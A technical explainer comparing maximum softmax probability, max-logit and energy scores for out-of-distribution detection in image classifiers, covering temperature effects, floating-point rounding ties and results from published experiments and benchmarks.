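Lowering *T* shrinks all of these exponentials, but it shrinks those with larger gaps much faster. Take two classes with gaps of 1 and 2. At *T* = 1, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much as the second. At *T* = 0.1, it contributes about 22,000 times as much. In the limit, only the second-largest logit matters, and Cattelan and Silva show that MSP is then approximately

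1 / [1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)]

where *g* is the gap between the two largest logits. This increases with *g*, so at low temperatures MSP ranks inputs by that gap. The gap is an old confidence score in its own right: Cattelan and Silva trace its use to a 1990 system for reading handwritten zip codes.

At high temperatures, exp(−gap/*T*) is approximately 1 − gap/*T*, so MSP is approximately

1 / [*n* − (sum of the gaps)/*T*]

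This increases with the sum of the gaps, which is *n* times the difference between the largest logit and the average logit. MSP therefore ranks inputs by this difference, which gives the same ranking as LogitGap over all classes.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) derives this limit and tests it on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature made MSP a better detector, with little further change above about *T* = 100. The paper explains this using the next term in the approximation. At moderately high temperatures, MSP rises with the average gap but falls with the average squared gap. Among images with the same average gap, the familiar ones tended to have more uneven gaps, and therefore larger squared gaps, which lowered their scores. In one photograph of a dog, for example, the logit for "cat" was just below the logit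 for "dog", while the one for "truck" was far below. Raising the temperature further removes this effect.

A higher temperature thus helped MSP in one set of experiments and hurt energy in another. The identity can explain this, because the max-logit score equals the energy score plus *T* · log MSP at every temperature. When *T* is close to 0, the energy score nearly equals the max logit. When *T* is very high, the energy score is approximately the average logit plus *T* · log *n*, and *T* · log MSP is approximately the largest logit's lead over that average minus *T* · log *n*. If the average is a poor indicator of familiarity and the lead is a good one, raising the temperature should improve MSP and harm energy.

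Liang and colleagues go further and state a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is never higher than that of softmax confidence once *T* exceeds 2(*n* − 1). This can't be true in general if both thresholds accept the same share of ID inputs. Take four classes and *T* = 7, above the theorem's limit of 6. Let every ID input have logits (3, 0, 0, 0) and every OOD input have logits (12, 12, 12, 0). LogitGap is 3 for the ID inputs and 4 for the OOD inputs, so it ranks every OOD input above every ID input. MSP is 0.338 for the ID inputs and 0.314 for the OOD inputs, so it ranks them all correctly. The two scores converge to the same ranking at very high temperatures, but neither is guaranteed to be better at lower ones.

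### Probabilities that round to exactly 1

In exact arithmetic, MSP is always below 1 when there is more than one class, because every other class has a positive probability. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so it rounds the MSP of a sufficiently confident prediction to exactly 1. Inputs whose MSP rounds to 1 are tied, even if one prediction is much more confident than another.

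After division by the largest exponential, the softmax's denominator is 1 plus the contributions of the other classes. If those contributions are too small, adding them to 1 leaves 1. Blanchard and colleagues list the relevant limit for common number formats, and its logarithm gives the gap at which a single competing class disappears:

| Number format | Amount lost when added to 1 | Gap at which one competing class disappears |
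|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format) | 0.0039 | 5.5 |
| Standard 16-bit | 0.00049 | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

A two-class classifier might give one input the logits (20, 0) and another (30, 0). Their MSPs differ from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, so in 32-bit arithmetic both come out as exactly 1 and can't be used to rank the inputs. The max-logit scores are 20 and 30. The energy scores are also exactly 20 and 30 in 32-bit arithmetic, because for inputs this confident, −log MSP is too small to change numbers of that size.

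*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured how often this happens. The researchers had stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space, which made MSP's results much worse. Even at the usual 32 bits, many values still rounded to 1. The problem was most serious for a vision transformer (ViT), which in these tests was usually more accurate and more confident than the smaller convolutional networks (CNNs). These are some of the results for MSP. AUROC here measures how well MSP separates correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images, not ID from OOD inputs.

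| Network and dataset | Rounded to 1 at 32 bits | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC at 32 bits | AUROC at 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.79% | 69.30% | 85.85% | 94.90% |
| ViT, BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 52.59% | 72.65% | 88.88% | 94.35% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30.27% | 79.29% | 90.10% | 90.29% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.47% | 91.98% | 93.73% | 93.73% |
| CNN, house numbers | 17.29% | 89.59% | 92.81% | 92.87% |

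The loss at 32 bits is 9 percentage points for the transformer on CIFAR-10 but at most 0.06 points for any of the CNNs. The number of ties doesn't determine the loss by itself. On CIFAR-100, nearly a third of the transformer's predictions were tied, but the loss was only 0.19 points. Ties among correct predictions don't affect AUROC, which counts only pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction.

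The same rounding can distort OOD comparisons. AUROC normally counts a tied ID–OOD pair as half a win, so a tie lowers MSP's AUROC if exact arithmetic would have ranked the ID input higher. Max-logit and energy don't have these ties, so some of their advantage over MSP in a published table could come from rounding. FPR95 is less sensitive because its threshold is near the bottom of the ID scores, and ties at 1 don't affect it unless more than 95% of ID inputs are tied. In the transformer's CIFAR-10 results, where 81.79% of ID inputs were tied at 1, rounding would have lowered the AUROC without affecting the FPR95.

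Metrics that depend on the exact order of the inputs need a rule for ties. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all possible orders of the tied inputs when it computes the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. The result then doesn't depend on the order in which the tied inputs are stored, but averaging doesn't recover the ranking lost to the ties.

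Recovering it requires avoiding the rounding. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Converting to 64 bits is safer, because a temperature can change the ranking as well as prevent ties. Even at 64 bits, 1.88% of the transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions still rounded to 1.

Another option is to compute log MSP, often called log-softmax, directly instead of taking the logarithm of a computed MSP. 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1, so the values −2 × 10⁻⁹ and −9 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the two inputs above are easy to tell apart. But Blanchard and colleagues warn that a program that first adds a tiny number to 1 and then takes the logarithm gets log 1 = 0, which ties the inputs again. They recommend the standard function log1p, which takes the tiny number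 itself and accurately returns the logarithm of 1 plus that number.

Computing log MSP by subtracting the energy score from the max logit loses small differences sooner than computing MSP directly. Near 20, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so if the largest logit is 20, a single competing class stops affecting the energy score once its logit is about 14 lower, while it can still affect MSP.

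One can also rank inputs by the probability that the top class is wrong. *Identifying civilians killed by police with distantly supervised entity-event extraction* (2017) describes a system that ranked people named in news reports by the probability that police had killed them. Many of these probabilities rounded to 1 and so tied. Ranking by the logarithm of the complementary probability removed nearly all the ties. For MSP, the equivalent is to add up the other classes' probabilities, without subtracting MSP from 1, and rank inputs with smaller sums as more familiar.

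The energy score can overflow if a program computes the exponentials without first subtracting the largest logit. The largest standard 16-bit floating-point number is about 65,500, and the exponential of 11.19, the largest logit of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 image, is about 72,000. The sum would overflow to infinity, as it would for every other input with a logit above about 11.1, so all these inputs would get the same score. Subtracting the largest logit first and adding it back after taking the logarithm avoids this, and common software libraries already do so.

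## The proposers' own experiments

The algebra doesn't determine which score works best on real images. The first evidence came from the researchers who proposed the max-logit and energy scores. Each group compared its own score with MSP, but neither tested the other's score.

### Max-logit with many similar classes

Hendrycks and colleagues expected MSP to work poorly when a classifier has many similar classes. Suppose an ImageNet classifier is given a photo of a dog that could belong to any of three breeds. It assigns each of those breeds a logit of 15 and the other 997 classes a logit of 0, so the MSP is 0.33. For an unfamiliar object, it assigns one class a logit of 9 and the other 999 a logit of 0, so the MSP is 0.89. MSP therefore ranks the unfamiliar object as more familiar than the dog. The dog scores higher on both max-logit (15 versus 9) and energy (16.1 versus 9.1).

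To test max-logit, they used one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and another trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. Three of the OOD sets were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every pixel value is randomly either the lowest or the highest possible) and computer-generated blobs. The others contained real images. These are the AUROCs, in per cent:

| OOD set | ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet, max-logit | Places365, MSP | Places365, max-logit |
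|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 89 | 93 |
| Blobs | 80 | 79 | 72 | 98 |
| Textures | 80 | 87 | 65 | 79 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 75 | 77 | – | – |
| Places365 (scenes) | 79 | 83 | – | – |
| Places69 (scenes of other kinds) | – | – | 61 | 64 |

With Places365 as the ID data, the average AUROC was 76.0% for MSP and 85.8% for max-logit. With ImageNet, max-logit averaged 87.2%, but MSP's average is 84.6% in the paper's main results and 85.2% in its appendix. In the rows above, MSP averages 83.8% over all six sets and 84.6% without the blobs, so the main results seem to compare five sets for MSP with six for max-logit. Over the same six sets, max-logit's average is about 3.5 points higher.

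In an earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10 and found almost no difference between MSP (90.08%) and max-logit (90.22%). They concluded that small datasets had hidden max-logit's advantage.

The three synthetic sets raise max-logit's average gain on Places365 from 8.5 points to about 10, and the blobs alone account for more than half of the total gain. The gain is only 3 points on the scenes of other kinds, which are the closest to the training data. On ImageNet, the synthetic sets lower the average, since the gain is 4.3 points on the three sets of real images and 2.7 on the synthetic ones. So max-logit's advantage in these tests doesn't depend on the synthetic sets, although they make it look larger on Places365.

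### Is dispersed probability the reason?

The contrast with CIFAR-10 fits the explanation that probability spreads over similar classes, but it is weak evidence for it. The experiments also differed in their networks, image sizes and OOD sets. Places365 has fewer classes than ImageNet, yet max-logit gained more on it. (Scene classes may overlap more than object classes, which would rescue the explanation.)

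A test that Hendrycks and colleagues added later is more convincing. They trained three networks on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, with roughly 11,000 classes, and tested them on real photographs of species that don't appear in ImageNet-21K. The species fell into ten groups, from amphibians to protozoa. Max-logit raised the average AUROC from 54.6% to 63.2% for a convolutional network, from 53.7% to 61.9% for a vision transformer and from 54.7% to 62.5% for an MLP-Mixer. It did better in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were mammals for the transformer and mammals for the Mixer.

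For the convolutional network, MSP's AUROC was below 50% on six of the ten groups. On amphibians it was 40.1%, so the classifier was usually more confident about an unknown amphibian than about an image of a class it had learned. We would expect this if the classifier often split its probability for familiar images among thousands of fine-grained classes. Max-logit's AUROC on amphibians was 48.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

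They also built a detector to check their explanation. For each class, they averaged the softmax probabilities of the validation images that the classifier had assigned to that class, which gave a typical profile. For some dog breeds, the probability in this profile might be split between several similar breeds. They then scored each new image by how far its probabilities were from the nearest profile, measured by KL divergence. This score doesn't penalise a familiar image for having dispersed probabilities if images of its class usually have them.

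The detector's average AUROC was 88.7% on ImageNet and 85.8% on Places365, about as good as max-logit. It uses only softmax probabilities, so it ignores the common level of the logits, as MSP does. MSP's weakness may therefore come partly from keeping only the largest probability, not just from what the softmax discards. The detector did less well on the three ImageNet sets of real images, averaging 81.0%, compared with 82.3% for max-logit and 78.0% for MSP.

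Liang and colleagues later found that MSP did best with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 84.62%, followed by max-logit at 84.33% and energy at 84.03%. This suggests that dispersed ID images are not the full explanation. If they were, energy should do even better than max-logit, because it adds the most to inputs with dispersed probability.

### Several objects in one image

Hendrycks and colleagues' largest gains came from classifiers that can assign several labels to one photograph. During training, these turn each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability instead of using a softmax, so a photograph of a person with a dog can have a high probability for both. Applying a softmax afterwards splits the probability between the two labels, and the largest may be only about 0.5 even if both logits are high.

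The researchers trained such classifiers on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, and used images from 20 other classes, including dolphins and sunflowers, as OOD images. Replacing MSP with max-logit raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 70.7% to 90.3% on MS-COCO. These results support the explanation based on dispersed probability, but the test is rather unfair to MSP, which assumes that exactly one class is correct.

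The same experiment also tested the average logit as a score. Its AUROC was 47.9% on PASCAL VOC and 55.5% on MS-COCO, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Max-logit's advantage there therefore can't come from the average logit being a good detector by itself.

Dispersion can also matter when there are few classes. In a simulated driving dataset, the network assigned each pixel to one of 12 classes, such as road or vehicle, and the detector had to find pixels belonging to strange objects. AUROC was 89.3% for max-logit and 87.7% for MSP. On real driving scenes, it was 92.6% for max-logit and 87.7% for MSP. Both scores produced false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects, but max-logit produced fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the classifier's confidence drops at an edge as the prediction changes from one class to another, but the largest logit may stay about the same.

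### Energy on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a WideResNet, a wider variant of the ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of six OOD sets they compared it with MSP on the same network:

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
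| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| House numbers | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 18-point fall in average FPR95. But average AUROC rose by only 1 point, and average AUPR fell from 97.92% to 97.83%. On textures and house numbers, the energy score had the better FPR95 but the worse AUROC.

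These results are compatible because FPR95 depends on a single threshold. For example, a test with twenty ID inputs and ten OOD inputs has 200 ID-OOD pairs. In this example, the top seventeen ID inputs score above every OOD input. One OOD input scores above the eighteenth ID input, five score above the nineteenth, and all ten score above the last. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. A threshold that accepts nineteen ID inputs (95%) also accepts five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 50%.

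If another score moves the nineteenth ID input above two of those five OOD inputs and changes nothing else, the FPR95 falls from 50% to 30%. But only two of the 200 pairs have changed, so the AUROC rises from 92% to 93%. This is close to the average change Liu and colleagues found.

The AUROC can even fall while the FPR95 improves. Suppose the new score also moves the highest OOD input up past seven more ID inputs. This doesn't change the threshold or the FPR95, but it adds seven losing pairs, which lowers the AUROC to 89.5%.

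Similarly, energy must have accepted more textures than MSP did at some thresholds that accept less than 95% of ID inputs. 100% minus the AUROC is the share of OOD inputs accepted, averaged over every possible share of ID inputs accepted. For textures, this average rose from 11.5% with MSP to 14.8% with energy. Thresholds that accept more than 95% of ID inputs make up too little of the average to explain the whole rise.

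Liu and colleagues didn't examine which images changed rank, but the amount that energy adds when probability is spread across several classes could explain both changes. Higher scores for CIFAR-10 images that look like two classes at once, such as a cat that resembles a dog, would allow a stricter threshold. Texture images with large logits for several classes might also rise above clear photographs of familiar objects.

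FPR95 is the relevant metric if the system has to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and energy had the better FPR95 on all six sets. If the system answers only when an input looks very familiar, the table gives much less reason to prefer energy, and MSP may well be the better choice on textures.

### How far the energy results extend

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, energy lowered the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised the average AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. Most of the improvement in FPR95 came from the cropped LSUN images, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. On the other five sets, FPR95 improved by only about 2 points on average, and on house numbers it got slightly worse. AUROC improved more evenly, with gains on all six sets and an average gain of 2.9 points even without cropped LSUN.

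Liu and colleagues also trained a network on house numbers. Using energy instead of MSP lowered the average FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83% and raised the average AUROC from 96.33% to 97.18%, and both metrics improved on every OOD set. Their case for energy over MSP therefore doesn't depend on one choice of ID data.

The result depends on one type of network, however, and the proposers don't report how much it varies between training runs. They averaged over ten random batches of test images, which reduces the noise from choosing images but not from training. The six OOD sets used with the CIFAR networks all show textures, house numbers or scenes, which count as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. They report an energy AUROC of 87% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, but not the same network's MSP result.

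The experiments didn't include max-logit as a baseline, so they don't support Guarrera and colleagues' claim that this work demonstrated that using all the logits detects more OOD examples than using only the largest. Energy often beat MSP, but energy and max-logit are nearly equal when the classifier is confident, so max-logit might have done about as well as energy on CIFAR-10.

### Max-logit with better-trained networks

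A later comparison appears to show max-logit well ahead of energy. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, studied a task closely related to OOD detection, in which a classifier must recognise images from classes that were missing from its training. They also tested max-logit on the same six OOD sets that Liu and colleagues had used, and listed these average AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
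|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.9% | 75.5% |
| Energy | 91.9% | 79.6% |
| Max-logit | 95.1% | 80.8% |

The MSP and energy figures come from earlier papers and match Liu and colleagues' results for their own WideResNet. The max-logit figures come from different WideResNets, which other researchers trained with more elaborate data augmentation. The max-logit figures therefore differ from the others in both the network and the score used.

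The 3.2-point gap between energy and max-logit on CIFAR-10 is more likely to come from the network than from the score. For the score to cause it, energy would have to order at least 3.2% of the ID–OOD pairs differently from max-logit, and nearly all of those differences would have to favour max-logit. That is possible, but the two scores rarely differ by much with ten classes and a confident classifier. In Liang and colleagues' test with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the two scores' AUROCs differed by 0.05 points.

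Changing the network can easily have an effect of this size. In another experiment, Vaze and colleagues used max-logit on two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one they trained themselves and a stronger one from the same source as the WideResNets above. The stronger network raised the AUROC from 77.7% to 83.2% with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and from 83.3% to 88.9% with house numbers. Energy would probably also score close to 95% on the network that gave max-logit its 95.1%.

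Vaze and colleagues emphasise the classifier, and their main finding is that networks with higher accuracy on familiar classes are also better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Across three training methods and several small datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

They also compared MSP and max-logit using the same training for both. In these tests, the network learned some of a dataset's classes and had to detect images of other classes. In "CIFAR+10" and "CIFAR+50", it learned four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unfamiliar images came from 10 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes respectively. The first results column gives the MSP figures that earlier papers had usually quoted.

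| Test | Classes learned | MSP, earlier training | MSP, better training | Max-logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| House numbers | 6 | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 81.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

On average, better training raised MSP's AUROC by 13.9 points, and switching to max-logit added 1.7. The switch helped in every test, but a comparison that changed both at once would overstate the benefit of max-logit, because most of the gain came from training.

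The gain from max-logit was largest with six CIFAR-10 classes and smallest with twenty Tiny ImageNet classes. If having many similar classes were the main reason for max-logit's advantage, we would expect the reverse. The comparison is confounded because only the Tiny ImageNet network was trained with heavily softened labels, but it suggests that something besides the number of classes affects the gain.

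### An explanation from the size of the features

Vaze and colleagues propose that max-logit works because it keeps information about the size of an image's features. The features are the numbers that a network computes just before the logits, and their size is their length as a vector. If the final layer has no added constants, doubling the features doubles every logit.

They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and measured the size of its features throughout training. Familiar and unfamiliar images had features of similar size at first, but the familiar images' features grew much more. The explanation is that larger features reduce the loss when the classifier is right, while smaller ones limit the loss on hard-to-classify training images. Unfamiliar images may then get small features because the network treats them like the hard ones. This helps fill the gap in Liu and colleagues'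 account of training, which doesn't cover OOD inputs.

In this network, max-logit had a noticeably higher AUROC than MSP, and the size of the features alone also worked well as a score. MSP reflects the size of the features too, but only when the logits differ, because the softmax cancels a constant added to every logit but not a factor that multiplies them. Doubling the logits (5, 0, 0, 0) raises the MSP from 0.980 to 0.9999, while doubling (4, 4, 4, 4) leaves it at 0.25. Vaze and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the softmax cancels out information about feature size.

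A final comparison on Tiny ImageNet used a simpler training method and changed only the score. Max-logit raised the AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered a combined measure, which also requires the classifier to label familiar images correctly, from 51.4% to 50.7%.

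## Common benchmarks with the network held fixed

To compare scores fairly, researchers must compute them from the same trained network on the same test images. Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 partly because such comparisons were rare. They looked at the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets.

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K), they trained a ResNet-18 with the standard cross-entropy loss and computed every post-hoc score from its outputs. They repeated the training three times to see how much the results vary. For ImageNet-1K they used a single public ResNet-50, so those results don't show variation between training runs.

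They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images from the OOD sets because these overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and a detector that correctly accepted them would be marked wrong. They left out the resized LSUN images, which Liu and colleagues had used, because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect. For methods with settings to tune, they held out validation images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. This doesn't affect our three scores, which have nothing to tune at *T* = 1.

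The results still depend on the choice of OOD sets and on how they are averaged. For example, ImageNet's near-OOD result gives equal weight to SSB-hard (49,000 images) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images). The three runs also measure only the variation between networks trained in the same way, not how the results would change with a different architecture or training method.

### Results for ResNets

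These are the AUROCs, with the standard deviation over three runs where there is one:

| Training data | OOD sets | MSP | Energy | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 ± 0.25% | 87.58 ± 0.46% | 87.52 ± 0.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 ± 0.43% | 91.21 ± 0.92% | 91.10 ± 0.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 ± 0.11% | 80.91 ± 0.08% | 81.05 ± 0.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 ± 0.44% | 79.77 ± 0.61% | 79.67 ± 0.57% |
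| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 ± 0.06% | 82.50 ± 0.05% | 82.90 ± 0.04% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 ± 0.09% | 90.86 ± 0.21% | 91.11 ± 0.19% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02% | 75.89% | 76.46% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23% | 89.47% | 89.57% |

(The far-OOD result for max-logit on CIFAR-100 comes from *RankOOD* (2025), which lists the benchmark's results for each OOD set.)

Energy and max-logit are never more than 0.6 points apart. Both always beat MSP on far-OOD images, by over 4 points on ImageNet-1K and by at most about 2 points on the other datasets. On near-OOD images, both are within 1 point of MSP, and energy is worse than MSP on three of the four datasets.

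On CIFAR-10, the differences between the scores are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for any ranking. On ImageNet-200, MSP's near-OOD lead over energy is 0.84 points and the standard deviations are only 0.05 and 0.06, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. Energy's near-OOD lead of 0.64 points on CIFAR-100 is also unlikely to be due to chance.

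Since all the scores come from the same three networks, we should strictly look at how much the difference in AUROC between two scores varies across networks. If one network is good for both energy and max-logit and another is bad for both, each AUROC can vary a lot while the difference between them stays small and consistent. The benchmark's table doesn't give the spread of these differences.

In the table, max-logit also takes every position that the identity allows. It is below both other scores on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, between them in three rows, and above both in the other four.

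### Which images produce the gain

The far-OOD averages combine test sets with very different results. On CIFAR-100, energy's AUROC is 3.1 points higher than MSP's for handwritten digits and 3.6 points higher for house numbers, but only 1.0 point higher for textures and 0.3 for scenes. Similarly, in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), max-logit's FPR95 is better than MSP's for both kinds of digits but slightly worse for textures and scenes.

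Textures contribute more to energy's gain over MSP on ImageNet-1K. *TriScore* gives separate results for each dataset, using a ResNet-50 whose averages match the benchmark's. The gain is 6.3 points on textures, 4.2 on OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs, and 2.2 on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife and plant photographs.

### When energy and max-logit come apart

Zhang and colleagues also tried the scores on a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. It assigns a probability to every age from 0 to 100 and averages the ages using these probabilities as weights. The OOD images were textures and scenes, and the AUROCs were very different from those above:

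| OOD set | MSP | Energy | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.35% | 45.30% | 59.61% |
| Scenes | 39.73% | 63.65% | 41.47% |

Energy is 14 points below max-logit on textures and 22 points above it on scenes. The network probably spreads its probability over many neighbouring ages, since a face that looks 40 could also be 39 or 41. Energy adds −log MSP to the max logit, and this term can then be large and vary a lot between images.

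The identity also explains why the difference changes direction. MSP's AUROC on textures is above 50%, so textures tend to have lower MSPs than faces. Energy therefore adds more to the textures' scores, which makes them look more familiar. On scenes, MSP's AUROC is below 50%, so energy tends to add more to the faces' scores.

### Catching nearly all OOD images

*AOE* (2026) reports FPR95s for MSP and energy on the CIFAR benchmarks. Its AUROCs match Zhang and colleagues' exactly, so it presumably follows their definition of FPR95 as the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

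| Training data | OOD sets | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.17 ± 3.92% | 61.34 ± 4.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.72 ± 1.84% | 41.69 ± 5.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.80 ± 0.33% | 55.62 ± 0.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.70 ± 1.06% | 56.59 ± 1.38% |

On CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets, energy has a slightly higher AUROC than MSP, but the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags is 10 percentage points higher. This looks like the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result, in which energy lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 18 points.

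The networks and OOD sets were different, but the definition of FPR95 may explain much of the conflict. Liu and colleagues set the threshold from the ID images. With the definition used here, the threshold must be above nearly all OOD images, so a small group of OOD images with very high scores can make the detector reject many ID images. Energy could do well by one definition and badly by the other if it raises the scores of both hard ID images and some OOD images, as it may have done for Liu and colleagues.

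*BootOOD* (2025) supports this explanation. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy of 95.22%, compared with 95.06% for the benchmark's, so the results seem to come from different networks. Energy and max-logit again have much worse FPR95s than MSP, at about 67.5% versus 53.5% on near-OOD images and 40.6% versus 31.4% on far-OOD images.

The AUPRs in the same paper also fit this. With ID images as positives, OOD images near the top of the ranking lower the AUPR most, and MSP's AUPR is higher than energy's by 2.8 points on near-OOD images and 2.1 on far-OOD images. With OOD images as positives, ID images near the bottom lower it most, and energy's AUPR is higher by 1.5 points on near-OOD images and 1.2 on far-OOD images.

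For CIFAR-10 classifiers like these, MSP therefore seems better if the system must catch nearly every unfamiliar image, while energy may be better if it must accept nearly every familiar one, as in Liu and colleagues' test.

This doesn't hold on ImageNet-1K. In *TriScore*'s ResNet-50 results, far-OOD FPR95 averages 51.5% for MSP, 38.4% for energy and 38.2% for max-logit, under the same definition as in the table. On near-OOD, MSP is slightly better, at 65.7% versus 68.6% for energy and 67.8% for max-logit.

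Not every paper that reports these numbers contains a new test. *OODD* (2025), for instance, uses the ResNet-18s that the OpenOOD team released, and its CIFAR-100 results for energy and max-logit are the same as those in *RankOOD*. This agreement confirms the figures but doesn't show whether they hold for other networks.

### New classes and new image styles

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the same six OOD sets that Liu and colleagues used. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the average AUROC was 93.41% for MSP, 94.53% for energy and 94.38% for max-logit. These results are averages over five runs, but they don't report the spread.

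Energy came first and max-logit second on all six sets. Liu and colleagues had found that energy's AUROC was worse than MSP's on textures and house numbers, so those losses may have been specific to their network. Without the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues excluded, energy's average gain over MSP is still 1.1 points.

With CIFAR-100 as the training data, energy's AUROC was 1.2 points higher than MSP's (79.92% versus 78.73%), compared with a 4.0-point gain in Liu and colleagues' paper. On the cropped LSUN images, which accounted for most of the FPR95 improvement in that paper, energy's AUROC was 1.1 points lower than MSP's.

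Wang and colleagues also ran four of Vaze and colleagues' tests, in which some classes are held back from training. MSP averaged 88.90%, energy 90.34% and max-logit 90.32%, and MSP came last in every test. Images from the held-back classes closely resemble the training data, so these results conflict with MSP's small near-OOD lead on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD. The number of classes and the training both differed, and either could explain the conflict.

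Their larger tests separate two things that OOD sets often mix together. One is a new class, such as a bird species that the classifier has never seen. The other is a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, such as a painting of a dog. They used ResNet-50s for ImageNet and for a collection of bird photographs, and split several tests into easy and hard versions. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | MSP | Energy | Max-logit |
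|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar classes, changed images** | | | |
| ImageNet, with noise, blur and other corruptions | 64.63% | 68.05% | 67.92% |
| ImageNet, artistic versions | 80.53% | 87.04% | 86.71% |
| Birds on other backgrounds, easy | 81.65% | 82.49% | 81.87% |
| Birds on other backgrounds, hard | 75.33% | 74.60% | 75.18% |
| **New classes** | | | |
| ImageNet, easy | 80.16% | 79.76% | 80.28% |
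| ImageNet, hard | 75.01% | 74.96% | 75.05% |
| Birds, easy | 88.11% | 88.81% | 88.29% |
| Birds, hard | 79.43% | 79.06% | 79.33% |

Energy beats MSP by 6.5 points on artistic versions of familiar objects and by 3.4 on corrupted photographs. On new classes, it is at most 0.7 points better and is slightly worse in three of the four tests. In similar tests with new kinds of cars and aircraft, the scores also differed by at most about 0.3 points. There is hardly any difference on new classes, although Wang and colleagues conclude that max-logit and energy consistently perform best.

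This may help explain the OpenOOD results for ImageNet-1K, where energy and max-logit gain more than 4 points on far-OOD images and almost nothing on near-OOD images. Far-OOD images such as textures differ from ImageNet photographs in appearance as well as in class, and the two scores may mainly reflect the difference in appearance.

Whether that is useful depends on what the detector is for. Wang and colleagues want to detect changes of style because classifiers make more mistakes on such images. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID, so they treat flagging it as a false alarm. When they added corrupted, artistic and newly collected ImageNet pictures to the ID images, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points. MSP's fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. Energy and max-logit could well lose more than MSP in such a test, since they are better at flagging the images that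 the detector should now accept.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account. It counts a success when the detector accepts an artistic picture of a dog and the classifier calls it a dog, or when the detector rejects an OOD image that the classifier would have labelled wrongly. The share of successes, averaged over thresholds, was 66.1% for MSP, 65.8% for max-logit and 65.5% for energy, so energy and max-logit lose their advantage.

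### Diseased apple leaves

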